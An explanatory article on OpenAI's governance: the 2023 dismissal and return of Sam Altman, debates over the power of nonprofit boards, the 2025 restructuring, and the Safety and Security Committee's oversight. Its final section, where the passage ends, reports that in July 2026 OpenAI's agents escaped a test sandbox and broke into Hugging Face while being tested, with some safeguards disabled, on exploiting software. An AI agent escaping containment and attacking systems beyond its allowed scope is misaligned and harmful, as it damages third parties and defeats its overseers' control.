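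OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. The law firm concluded that the old board had acted because trust between it and Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and reasons.

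WilmerHale's review supported parts of each side's case. It found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss Altman and had acted within it. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The review also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal, later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

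The finding about safety is consistent with Toner's statement in December 2023 and Murati's testimony that her concerns were about management. Press reports suggested somewhat wider concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had warned that Altman was not paying attention to the risks of AI. In court, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. These accounts are compatible if the directors didn't think any particular model was dangerous but doubted that Altman would tell them the truth about a dangerous model.

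OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings (OODAloop, 2024). The special committee's summary contains no ruling on whether Altman misled the directors about ChatGPT, the startup fund or safety reviews. It also omits the documents and interviews, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Three years after the dismissal, people still disagreed about exactly what had led to it, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

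After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a committee on the mission and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report problems.

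## What did the 2023 episode show about the power of a nonprofit board?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they agreed to take him back four days after announcing his dismissal. Some people think the structure failed, because the board had all the votes but didn't control the company's staff, computers or future funding. Others think the directors had enough power and used it badly. Critics of nonprofit control think directors who owned no shares should never have been able to endanger a company that others had funded. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, concluded in 2024 that governments must regulate AI companies because the companies can't reliably govern themselves.

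The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on which explanation is right. OpenAI needed better directors if the existing ones blundered, but if the structure failed, even excellent directors could lose in the same way.

### Why the power to dismiss was so weak

A board can usually replace a chief executive without risking the whole company. A car maker, for example, would still have its factories. But much of OpenAI's value lay in a few hundred skilled people who could leave, and it ran its models on Microsoft's computers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

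Altman had also built the relationship with Microsoft himself. He began seeking its investment in 2018, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Dismissing him put the company's staff, computing and future funding at risk.

A hypothetical board scores how well its company serves the mission. The company scores 100 under its current chief executive and would score 120 under a better one, but only 10 if most of the staff quit in protest at the dismissal. If the risk of a walkout is 10%, dismissing the chief executive gives an average score of 109, so it is worth trying. If the risk is 20%, the average is 98, and the board does better to keep a chief executive it believes is harming the mission. The break-even risk is about 18%.

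If the company scored only 50 under the current chief executive, the board could accept a risk of up to about 64%. The power to dismiss is therefore much more useful against a disastrous leader than against one the directors merely distrust.

Employees can raise the risk by threatening to leave, but only if the threat is believable. Someone who resigns alone loses colleagues and perhaps valuable shares. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone would have let OpenAI's employees keep their colleagues and their chief executive. Their open letter also showed each of them how many others were willing to go.

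A walkout wouldn't even have stopped the work, because the same researchers could have resumed it at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. So OpenAI's directors couldn't have ended the research by letting the company collapse, even if they had thought it was dangerous enough to justify doing so.

The old directors weren't in a position to keep Altman out, but they could still bargain over the terms of his return. In a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that employees had heard they had only two options: Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. Instead, he returned without a board seat, one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed, and the new board promised an investigation. These gains were partly temporary, since the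 new board gave him back his seat less than four months later.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers to buy a company that avoids pollution. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and the bidder offers $110. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, and their refusal alone would almost certainly not stop the takeover. Even shareholders who dislike pollution may therefore sell. Managers who foresee this may start polluting before a bid is made, to raise profits and keep their jobs.

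Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can protect a social commitment by taking power away from shareholders. They could write the commitment into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes or put a charitable foundation's board in charge. OpenAI had done much of this, but its board still lost the 2023 dispute over its firing of Sam Altman.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people, and that the main threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large claim on future profits and also provide something the company can't easily replace. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft could bring the company to a halt, whereas an unhappy shareholder can only sell or complain.

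Shares also make employees more willing to take risks. Someone who earns only a salary gains little if a company's risk succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, so they tend to prefer caution. An employee with shares could become rich if the risk succeeds, and AI researchers could find new jobs quickly if it failed. Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and at $80 billion in an employee share sale that closed in February 2024, so shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth about $2.8 million at the later one. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of share purchases and considering whether to value their OpenAI stock at zero.

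*Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account of the directors' defeat is partly speculation. Toner said some employees stood to make a lot of money from the coming sale, while others loved their team, wanted to keep their jobs or cared about the work. She also thought many were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. More than 90% of employees signed the letter, presumably including recent hires with few shares, so money is unlikely to explain all the signatures.

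The word "drift" also suggests a gradual change of purpose. The four days in November showed who had power over the board, but not that OpenAI had slowly given up its mission. Showing that would require evidence from many decisions over several years.

If superstakeholders were the problem, an AI developer should pay its staff differently. *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees more shares after three years if the company meets safety goals, and fewer if it has accidents. An outside evaluator would be a safer choice than the board to set those goals and measure safety, because a board that had drifted could set easy targets. Some harms might also take decades to appear, and few recruits would wait that long for their shares.

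Tying employees' shares to safety goals might make them more careful about releasing a model. It probably wouldn't have saved the board in 2023, because those shares would also have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed.

### Could better-prepared directors have won?

Many critics blame the directors. A commentary from the business school IMD describes "an air of desperate amateurishness". In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus defends the board's decision but quotes the journalist Kara Swisher calling the directors "a clod of a board". At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, witnesses said the directors had followed bad legal advice, but Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

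The directors told employees that Altman had not been candid but gave no examples, so employees had to trust the word of people most of them rarely saw. The directors also had no committed successor, since even Mira Murati, their interim chief executive, wanted Altman to stay.

They also had no allies who would defend them in public. Murati and Ilya Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, though they had supplied much of the evidence against him.

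According to Toner, the directors prepared so little because they told almost nobody except their lawyers, believing Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he suspected anything. Altman did resist once he knew. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a New Yorker article in which he describes setting up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his home and says his phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day. But Altman also says he was going to accept his dismissal at first, until others fought back.

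Secrecy allowed the directors to hold the vote, but it left them with little support afterwards. They could have taken a limited risk by asking Murati, before they voted, to commit to the job and to tell staff about her own complaints. If she had agreed, employees would have heard the case from an executive they knew. If she had refused, the directors would have learned how weak their position was while they could still change course. They could also have prepared a few documented examples to publish with the announcement.

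The structure made it harder for the board to prepare well, though. Toner called the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company. When the outside directors stopped believing him, they had few other ways to learn how employees would react. A nonprofit board with its own staff and regular private meetings with senior employees would have had a better chance under the same legal rules.

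The employees could help settle how much the directors' poor execution mattered by saying whether Sutskever's memo would have changed their minds. If it would have swayed many of them, the directors lost largely because they explained themselves badly. If most would have signed the letter anyway, better communication would have achieved little. The employees' answers would be less reliable today, because they know how rich the company became after Altman returned.

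### Was the nonprofit the mistake?

Some critics object to the directors having the power to dismiss Altman at all. Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and employees had spent years building it, while the outside directors could ruin it without losing any money of their own. Griffin writes that nonprofits "don't always prioritize the business and can risk its existence altogether", though she thinks nonprofit control may still suit OpenAI. The employees wrote in their letter that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

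However, the three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote, and he owned part of the company. By the 2026 trial he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He was the only one of the four directors to sign the employees' letter. His signing fits the view that owners take more care not to destroy a company, although he testified that he hadn't been worried about his shares.

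The investors had also accepted this risk by agreeing to put the mission above profit. OpenAI's website advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". They knew the directors had this power, though they could fairly complain that the directors had used it foolishly.

A board that is never allowed to risk the company's value can't stop the company when its most profitable product is also its most dangerous. The problem in 2023 was that OpenAI's directors took an enormous risk over conduct that, in WilmerHale's view, didn't require Altman's removal. The risk didn't lead to a lasting loss, since the share sale valuing the company at $80 billion closed three months later.

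Directors chosen by investors might have handled the dismissal better. If Microsoft had held a board seat, the other directors would have known before the vote how it was likely to react. But directors chosen by investors would also have had a strong reason to keep a chief executive who was making them rich, even if they didn't believe him.

At the trial, Sutskever said that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". A charity may need to change its structure to pursue its mission. But people who would profit from a change can say the same thing, so somebody without a financial interest has to check whether the mission requires it.

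### The former directors' call for regulation

Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal in The Economist in 2024 but wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024). They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff had made them more pessimistic.

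That September, Toner told a Senate subcommittee that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she said that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do, when a safety standard should have determined the launch date. She asked Congress to:

- require developers of high-stakes AI to disclose their safety tests, internal uses of models and real-world incidents
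- support independent audits, for example by requiring them for some systems and licensing the auditors
- protect employees who report safety concerns that existing whistleblower law doesn't cover
- clarify who pays when AI causes harm
- fund research into measuring AI's abilities and risks, and hire more technical experts.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar argument to senators. He said the incentive to release models quickly affected the whole industry, according to TechTarget. Frazier would go further and have a single federal authority, such as Congress, approve the corporate structure of frontier developers.

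Some of Toner's proposals would have helped the board in 2023. An independent auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had skipped the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Better protection might have encouraged executives to share their complaints sooner. None of the proposals would have stopped employees from threatening to leave.

Regulation, however, could have made the OpenAI researchers' threat to move to Microsoft less important for safety. The move would have taken them out of the nonprofit's control, but a federal safety rule would have applied at both companies. The board had authority only over its own company, which is the best argument for regulation to come out of the episode.

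Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to blame incentives, since otherwise they would have to blame themselves. They also didn't dismiss Altman over a particular decision that put profit ahead of safety. Profit may have affected the outcome mainly after the dismissal, when employees with valuable shares and a company that had invested billions both wanted him back.

AI companies can put pressure on governments too. Toner and McCauley warned that large developers might shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Business Insider notes that Altman was named to a federal advisory board on AI safety announced in April 2024. Toner was somewhat more hopeful the day after the November 2026 congressional elections. She said the industry's spending against candidates who wanted to regulate AI hadn't worked very well, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas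 de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said she would vote to dismiss Altman again, and that humanity would be in a bad position if its hopes depended on one trustworthy person.

### Did investors overrule safety?

People often describe the episode as a victory of investors over safety. The evidence supports only part of this.

WilmerHale found that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, and that they weren't worried about product safety or the pace of development. Griffin writes that the board cited safety concerns when it fired him, but its announcement mentioned only his lack of candour. No public evidence shows that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model.

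By Toner's account, safety was still part of the problem. She said in her 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Altman denies having misled people. When the interviewers asked OpenAI for a response, its chair, Bret Taylor, cited WilmerHale's finding and, as Transformer points out, didn't address Toner's specific claims. Her account is compatible with that finding if the directors distrusted Altman without objecting to any particular model.

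Investors had no vote on Altman's return, and Nadella denied demanding it. But Microsoft made the employees' threat much more believable by offering them jobs. It had its own reasons to act, since its share price had fallen noticeably when the news broke. Investors were also withdrawing from share purchases, which gave employees another reason to want the crisis to end. OpenAI's employees, with help from its largest investor, reversed the board's decision about whether it could trust the chief executive.

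The directors never asked employees to choose sides in a dispute over a dangerous model, which might have gone differently. Some employees had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and might have supported directors who showed them alarming test results. Others might have backed Altman for the same reasons as before.

### What one case can establish

The 2023 episode showed that a board can have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and still not control the company, though nobody can tell from one case how often this will happen. In November 2023, OpenAI had a popular chief executive, a large share sale pending, an investor ready to hire all its employees, and a board that had explained itself badly. Because all four were present at once, it is impossible to know from this case alone which of them the board could have overcome.

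Evidence from other companies could help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The structure failed | Even a well-prepared board loses if staff and suppliers can leave together | A board dismisses a popular chief executive at a similar company and keeps the staff |
| The directors failed | Most staff accept a dismissal if they see the evidence and trust the successor | Staff revolt against a dismissal that the board has prepared and explained well |
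| The nonprofit was the mistake | Directors with shares avoid dismissals that endanger the company | Boards chosen by investors cause similar crises about as often |
| Profit defeats self-governance | Companies of every legal form weaken voluntary limits when these become expensive | Developers repeatedly give up large profits when no law requires it |

The episode also provides little evidence about a board's other powers, because the directors used their most disruptive power against the person the company most depended on. Delaying a model for two months would have cost some revenue, but few employees would have resigned over it, and Microsoft would have had much less reason to offer the whole staff jobs.

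## What control did the nonprofit keep when OpenAI restructured in 2025?

The directors' defeat in November 2023 did not change the nonprofit's legal powers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The plan met strong opposition, and after the October 2025 restructuring the nonprofit had less power than before, but far more than OpenAI had first proposed.

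### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's business was then a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning it into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

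OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly so it could raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that the old structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

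The demand for conventional equity explains why OpenAI wanted to remove the cap on investors' returns, but not why the nonprofit had to stop appointing the board, since Anthropic's investors have accepted shares with almost no votes. OpenAI's second complaint does concern control, but the old structure deliberately kept investors' interests out of the board's decisions.

Under the plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion in January 2025. That was 19% of OpenAI at its latest valuation, or 9% at the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking from new investors.

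### The reversal of May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans in October 2024, after they became public. The nonprofit is a Delaware charity, and under state law she represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. She hired Moelis & Company as a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

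Critics outside government also objected. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that the charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and that building AGI was only one way to do that. The signatories argued that giving up control would therefore threaten that purpose, even if it helped the company build AGI faster. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, pressed California to intervene, as Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar recount in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

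On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI kept the financial part of its plan, and Altman told employees that the company would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Fortune (2025) reported that he also said better access to capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier.

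OpenAI may have had another motive for leaving the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. If one shareholder appoints the whole board, a hostile buyer can't replace the board by buying the other shares, which protects the company's current leaders as well as its mission.

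The May announcement didn't settle how much control the nonprofit would have. Jennings said she would check that it kept "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Not For Private Gain warned in a second letter that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into its certificate of incorporation. By default, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against profit, even if a charity appointed them.

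### Who can appoint and remove directors

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed their memorandum on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings announced a statement of no objection, meaning she would not oppose the restructuring. The two agreements contain largely the same commitments.

The nonprofit's control comes from its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group for as long as it holds them. These shares are separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake, so the nonprofit could sell that entire stake and still control the board, as Bracy and Aguilar explain.

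The agreements use the word "sole" for the nonprofit's power to appoint directors but not for its power to remove them, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes both powers as sole. Under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain cites, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

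Such a vote would be hard to win. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need support from the holders of about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft. The nonprofit doesn't need its ordinary shares to appoint directors, but keeping them helps protect those directors, because anyone who bought the shares could vote them for a removal.

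A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's website lists eight directors of the nonprofit, all but one of whom would also serve on OpenAI Group's board. On a board of seven, shareholders could remove two directors a year, but the nonprofit would choose their replacements. Not For Private Gain argues that any shareholder power to remove directors weakens the nonprofit's control, because a director who puts the mission first might worry about losing the seat.

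OpenAI also changed who can dismiss the chief executive. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), Schizer, who testified for Musk, found that new bylaws require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to vote for dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

The June 2026 list has six non-employee directors, so a two-thirds vote and a simple majority both require four votes. The higher threshold makes no difference now, but with five such directors, dismissal would take four votes instead of three. The decision's move to the company's board matters more. If the nonprofit's directors wanted a new chief executive and the company's directors refused, the nonprofit would first have to replace some of those directors. That would give the employees and investors who reversed the 2023 dismissal more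 time to organise.

OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's prior written consent to change the statement of its mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same consent for most changes that would give other shareholders a vote in electing directors.

The memorandum does not prevent the nonprofit's board from deciding to give up its Class N shares. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of those shares. This requirement gives the attorney general time to respond but no power to veto the decision.

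### Safety and security decisions

Not For Private Gain's second letter asked for a duty to put the mission above all else. OpenAI accepted that duty only for safety and security, where the directors of OpenAI Group must consider the mission alone. Not For Private Gain (2026) later called this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained.

In the earlier example of a model that might help an amateur attack a hospital, the directors of an ordinary PBC could count six months of lost revenue as a reason to release the model, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to. They can still consider patients who would benefit from it, because the mission is to benefit all of humanity. A director might also argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue the mission. The rule doesn't clearly exclude that argument, and a company that loses billions of dollars a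 quarter could make it about almost any product.

The nonprofit can also act more directly through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release or order lesser steps to reduce a risk. OpenAI promised that a contract between the nonprofit and the company would give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

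The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was the first chair under the agreements. He can attend all company board and committee meetings, and must receive the information the company's directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they receive. He still depends on managers to inform those directors, and the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

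### Two boards with mostly the same members

The agreements require at least one more of the nonprofit's directors to leave the company's board within a year of the restructuring. If the nonprofit keeps eight directors, six can still serve on both boards.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both know the business well, and the nonprofit is less likely to be caught unprepared as it was in 2023. But these directors would have to judge their own work if the nonprofit asked whether OpenAI Group's board was neglecting the mission. To remove the company's directors, they would have to remove themselves or their colleagues. The two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board could raise the question, but the other six could outvote them.

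Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can keep the two roles apart. If most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the group argues, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove directors becomes "effectively meaningless". The yearly training on their duties is supposed to help, but outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide it.

The nonprofit would be more independent if a majority of its directors, five on a board of eight, served nowhere else in OpenAI. Those directors would know less about the daily business, so they would need staff to keep them informed. The agreements help a little by requiring OpenAI Group to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

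### Terms the agreements leave vague

The mission-only rule covers "safety and security issues", a phrase that Bracy and Aguilar say OpenAI Group's articles of incorporation don't define. Under the California memorandum, the phrase includes everything the SSC decides. A decision about whether to delay a dangerous model clearly falls under the rule. A decision to move computers from safety research to ChatGPT might too, depending on who classifies it, but the memorandum doesn't assign that job to anyone. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where a company could profit by opposing a law that would make AI safer.

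The full extent of the SSC's powers is also unclear. They come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, which had not been published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. The committee's approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring, which outsiders can't easily find out.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. Employees and managers don't count as independent, and neither does anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides which relationships and interests are disqualifying, so a director whose own business buys heavily from OpenAI could count as independent if the other directors saw no problem.

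OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". Delaware law doesn't require this of a PBC. But the attorneys general set no measures of progress, and the memorandum doesn't mention an outside auditor for the report. OpenAI might try to satisfy the requirement by reporting how many people use ChatGPT. The public would learn much more about the nonprofit's control from a report on how often the SSC had delayed a release, and why.

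The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter and describe it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival would legally bind the company only if it appeared in the certificate of incorporation, which it doesn't.

### Decisions the nonprofit gave up

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the whole business and could overrule any decision. It can now directly veto decisions on safety and security, as well as the few matters that need its written consent. On everything else, from prices to advertising, it has to work through the directors it appoints, who must balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

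The nonprofit's largest loss may be its control over AGI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. Transformer reports that the new deal lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Microsoft also keeps access to confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first.

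The SSC could still halt an AGI model that it considered dangerous. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could also have decided that a public body should run a safe AGI model, so that no company could grow immensely rich from it. It would now have to persuade OpenAI Group's directors, who must consider shareholders' interests on such questions, and Microsoft would keep its contract.

### What the nonprofit gave up with the profit cap

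Before the restructuring, investors and employees held capped claims, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above the caps. The restructuring replaced all of these with ordinary shares. The nonprofit's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the time.

Let V be the company's eventual value to its owners, and C the most that capped investors and employees could have collected in total. The nonprofit used to have a claim to V − C, or to nothing if V was less than C. It now has a claim to 0.26V. The old claim was worth more if V − C is greater than 0.26V, which happens when V is more than about 1.35 times C.

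In an illustrative case, C is $1 trillion. The break-even value is then about $1.35 trillion.

| Value of the company (V) | Nonprofit's old claim | Nonprofit's new claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $852 billion | Nothing | $222 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The restructuring therefore leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but worse off if AGI makes OpenAI as valuable as its founders thought it might.

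A claim that pays only in the best outcomes can still be worth more on average than one that pays in every outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth $500 billion. With C still at $1 trillion, the old claim would pay $9 trillion in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of $900 billion. The new claim would pay $2.6 trillion or $130 billion, an average of $377 billion. The trade would be a bad one for the nonprofit on average, even though the new terms would pay it more nine times out of ten.

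The answer depends heavily on C, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If C were $200 billion, the break-even value would be $270 billion, about half of what investors thought OpenAI was worth when it restructured. C would have grown as OpenAI sold more capped interests and as the reported yearly increases raised the cap.

The formula also omits the nonprofit's stake of about 2% in the old company, which Reuters reported in 2023, according to Not For Private Gain. That stake gave the nonprofit a small claim even below the caps. The formula also assumes that V would be the same with or without the cap. If investors had refused to put enough money into a capped company, OpenAI might have fallen behind and V might have been much smaller. That is the best argument for removing the cap, although OpenAI had raised billions of dollars with it in place.

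New share sales also reduce the nonprofit's 26% stake. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, including the new money. If investors paid the whole amount for new shares and the nonprofit bought none, its stake would fall to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion instead of the $222 billion in the table.

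However, the nonprofit also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. It receives these shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years, and it receives more of them the further the price has risen. A tenfold share price would value the company at about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. In the illustrative case, the nonprofit would therefore get nothing from the warrant at valuations between $1.35 trillion and $5 trillion, where it is already worse off than under the cap.

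OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant could bring. A later tax filing showed that the nonprofit held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant, though the report doesn't use the word. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the two together came to about 31% of its value.

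The change also affects the nonprofit's incentives. The nonprofit used to gain almost nothing from extra profit while the company was worth less than C. It now gains about a quarter of every dollar added to the company's value, and perhaps more if the warrant pays out. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the SSC favour speed when the public needs caution. OpenAI's description of the warrant reduces this concern, because the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, and a six-month delay to one model might barely affect that price. The ordinary shares may influence the directors more, since a delay could reduce the shares' value immediately.

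### Improvement or loss?

People who call the result an improvement and people who call it a loss are often comparing it with different things. The table shows the main differences and draws mostly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | On all decisions | No | On safety and security only |
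| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the board; veto on safety and security |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, and all profits above the caps | About $30 billion in shares, as reported | 26% of the shares, and a warrant |

Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the December 2024 plan, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" but maintained that the restructuring was contrary to the charity's mission. The improvement is hard to dispute, because the nonprofit can now forbid OpenAI Group from releasing a dangerous model, whereas under the earlier plan it would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

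The argument that the deal took value from a charity is based on the first column. According to Transformer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company's shares because it was selling its claim on the enormous profits AGI might bring. The 31% suggested by the tax filing is well below that. OpenAI says its directors took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. California's attorney general accepted OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, but the memorandum shows that he relied on information from the company. Outsiders can't check who is right without knowing the old caps and the full terms of the warrant.

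The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen raised a more basic objection in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. It argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal powers, and urged the attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. A larger stake would not have answered that complaint, because it would not have made the nonprofit's directors any more willing to overrule the company.

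## How has OpenAI's nonprofit used its powers since 2025?

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to this on 12 May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company didn't push back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript in its September update on the settlement and treats his testimony as evidence that the SSC's power to halt a release is real.

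The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The nonprofit's board defined the SSC's powers in September 2024, so one or both of the delays may have come before the settlement of October 2025. The public also doesn't know how many models the committee has reviewed. Two formal delays would suggest a stricter committee if it had reviewed ten models than if it had reviewed fifty. The length of the delays matters too, since a two-day wait for a missing test result would burden the company far less than a two-month wait for new safeguards.

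The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

The SSC has to step in if it wants to stop a release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains. When the committee does not step in, outsiders cannot tell whether it looked carefully and found no problem or never heard about one.

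### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models set up to carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI was testing how well these could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the tests in a "sandbox", an environment cut off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI had not intended the agents to attack a real company, but they got out of the sandbox while trying to solve the tests.

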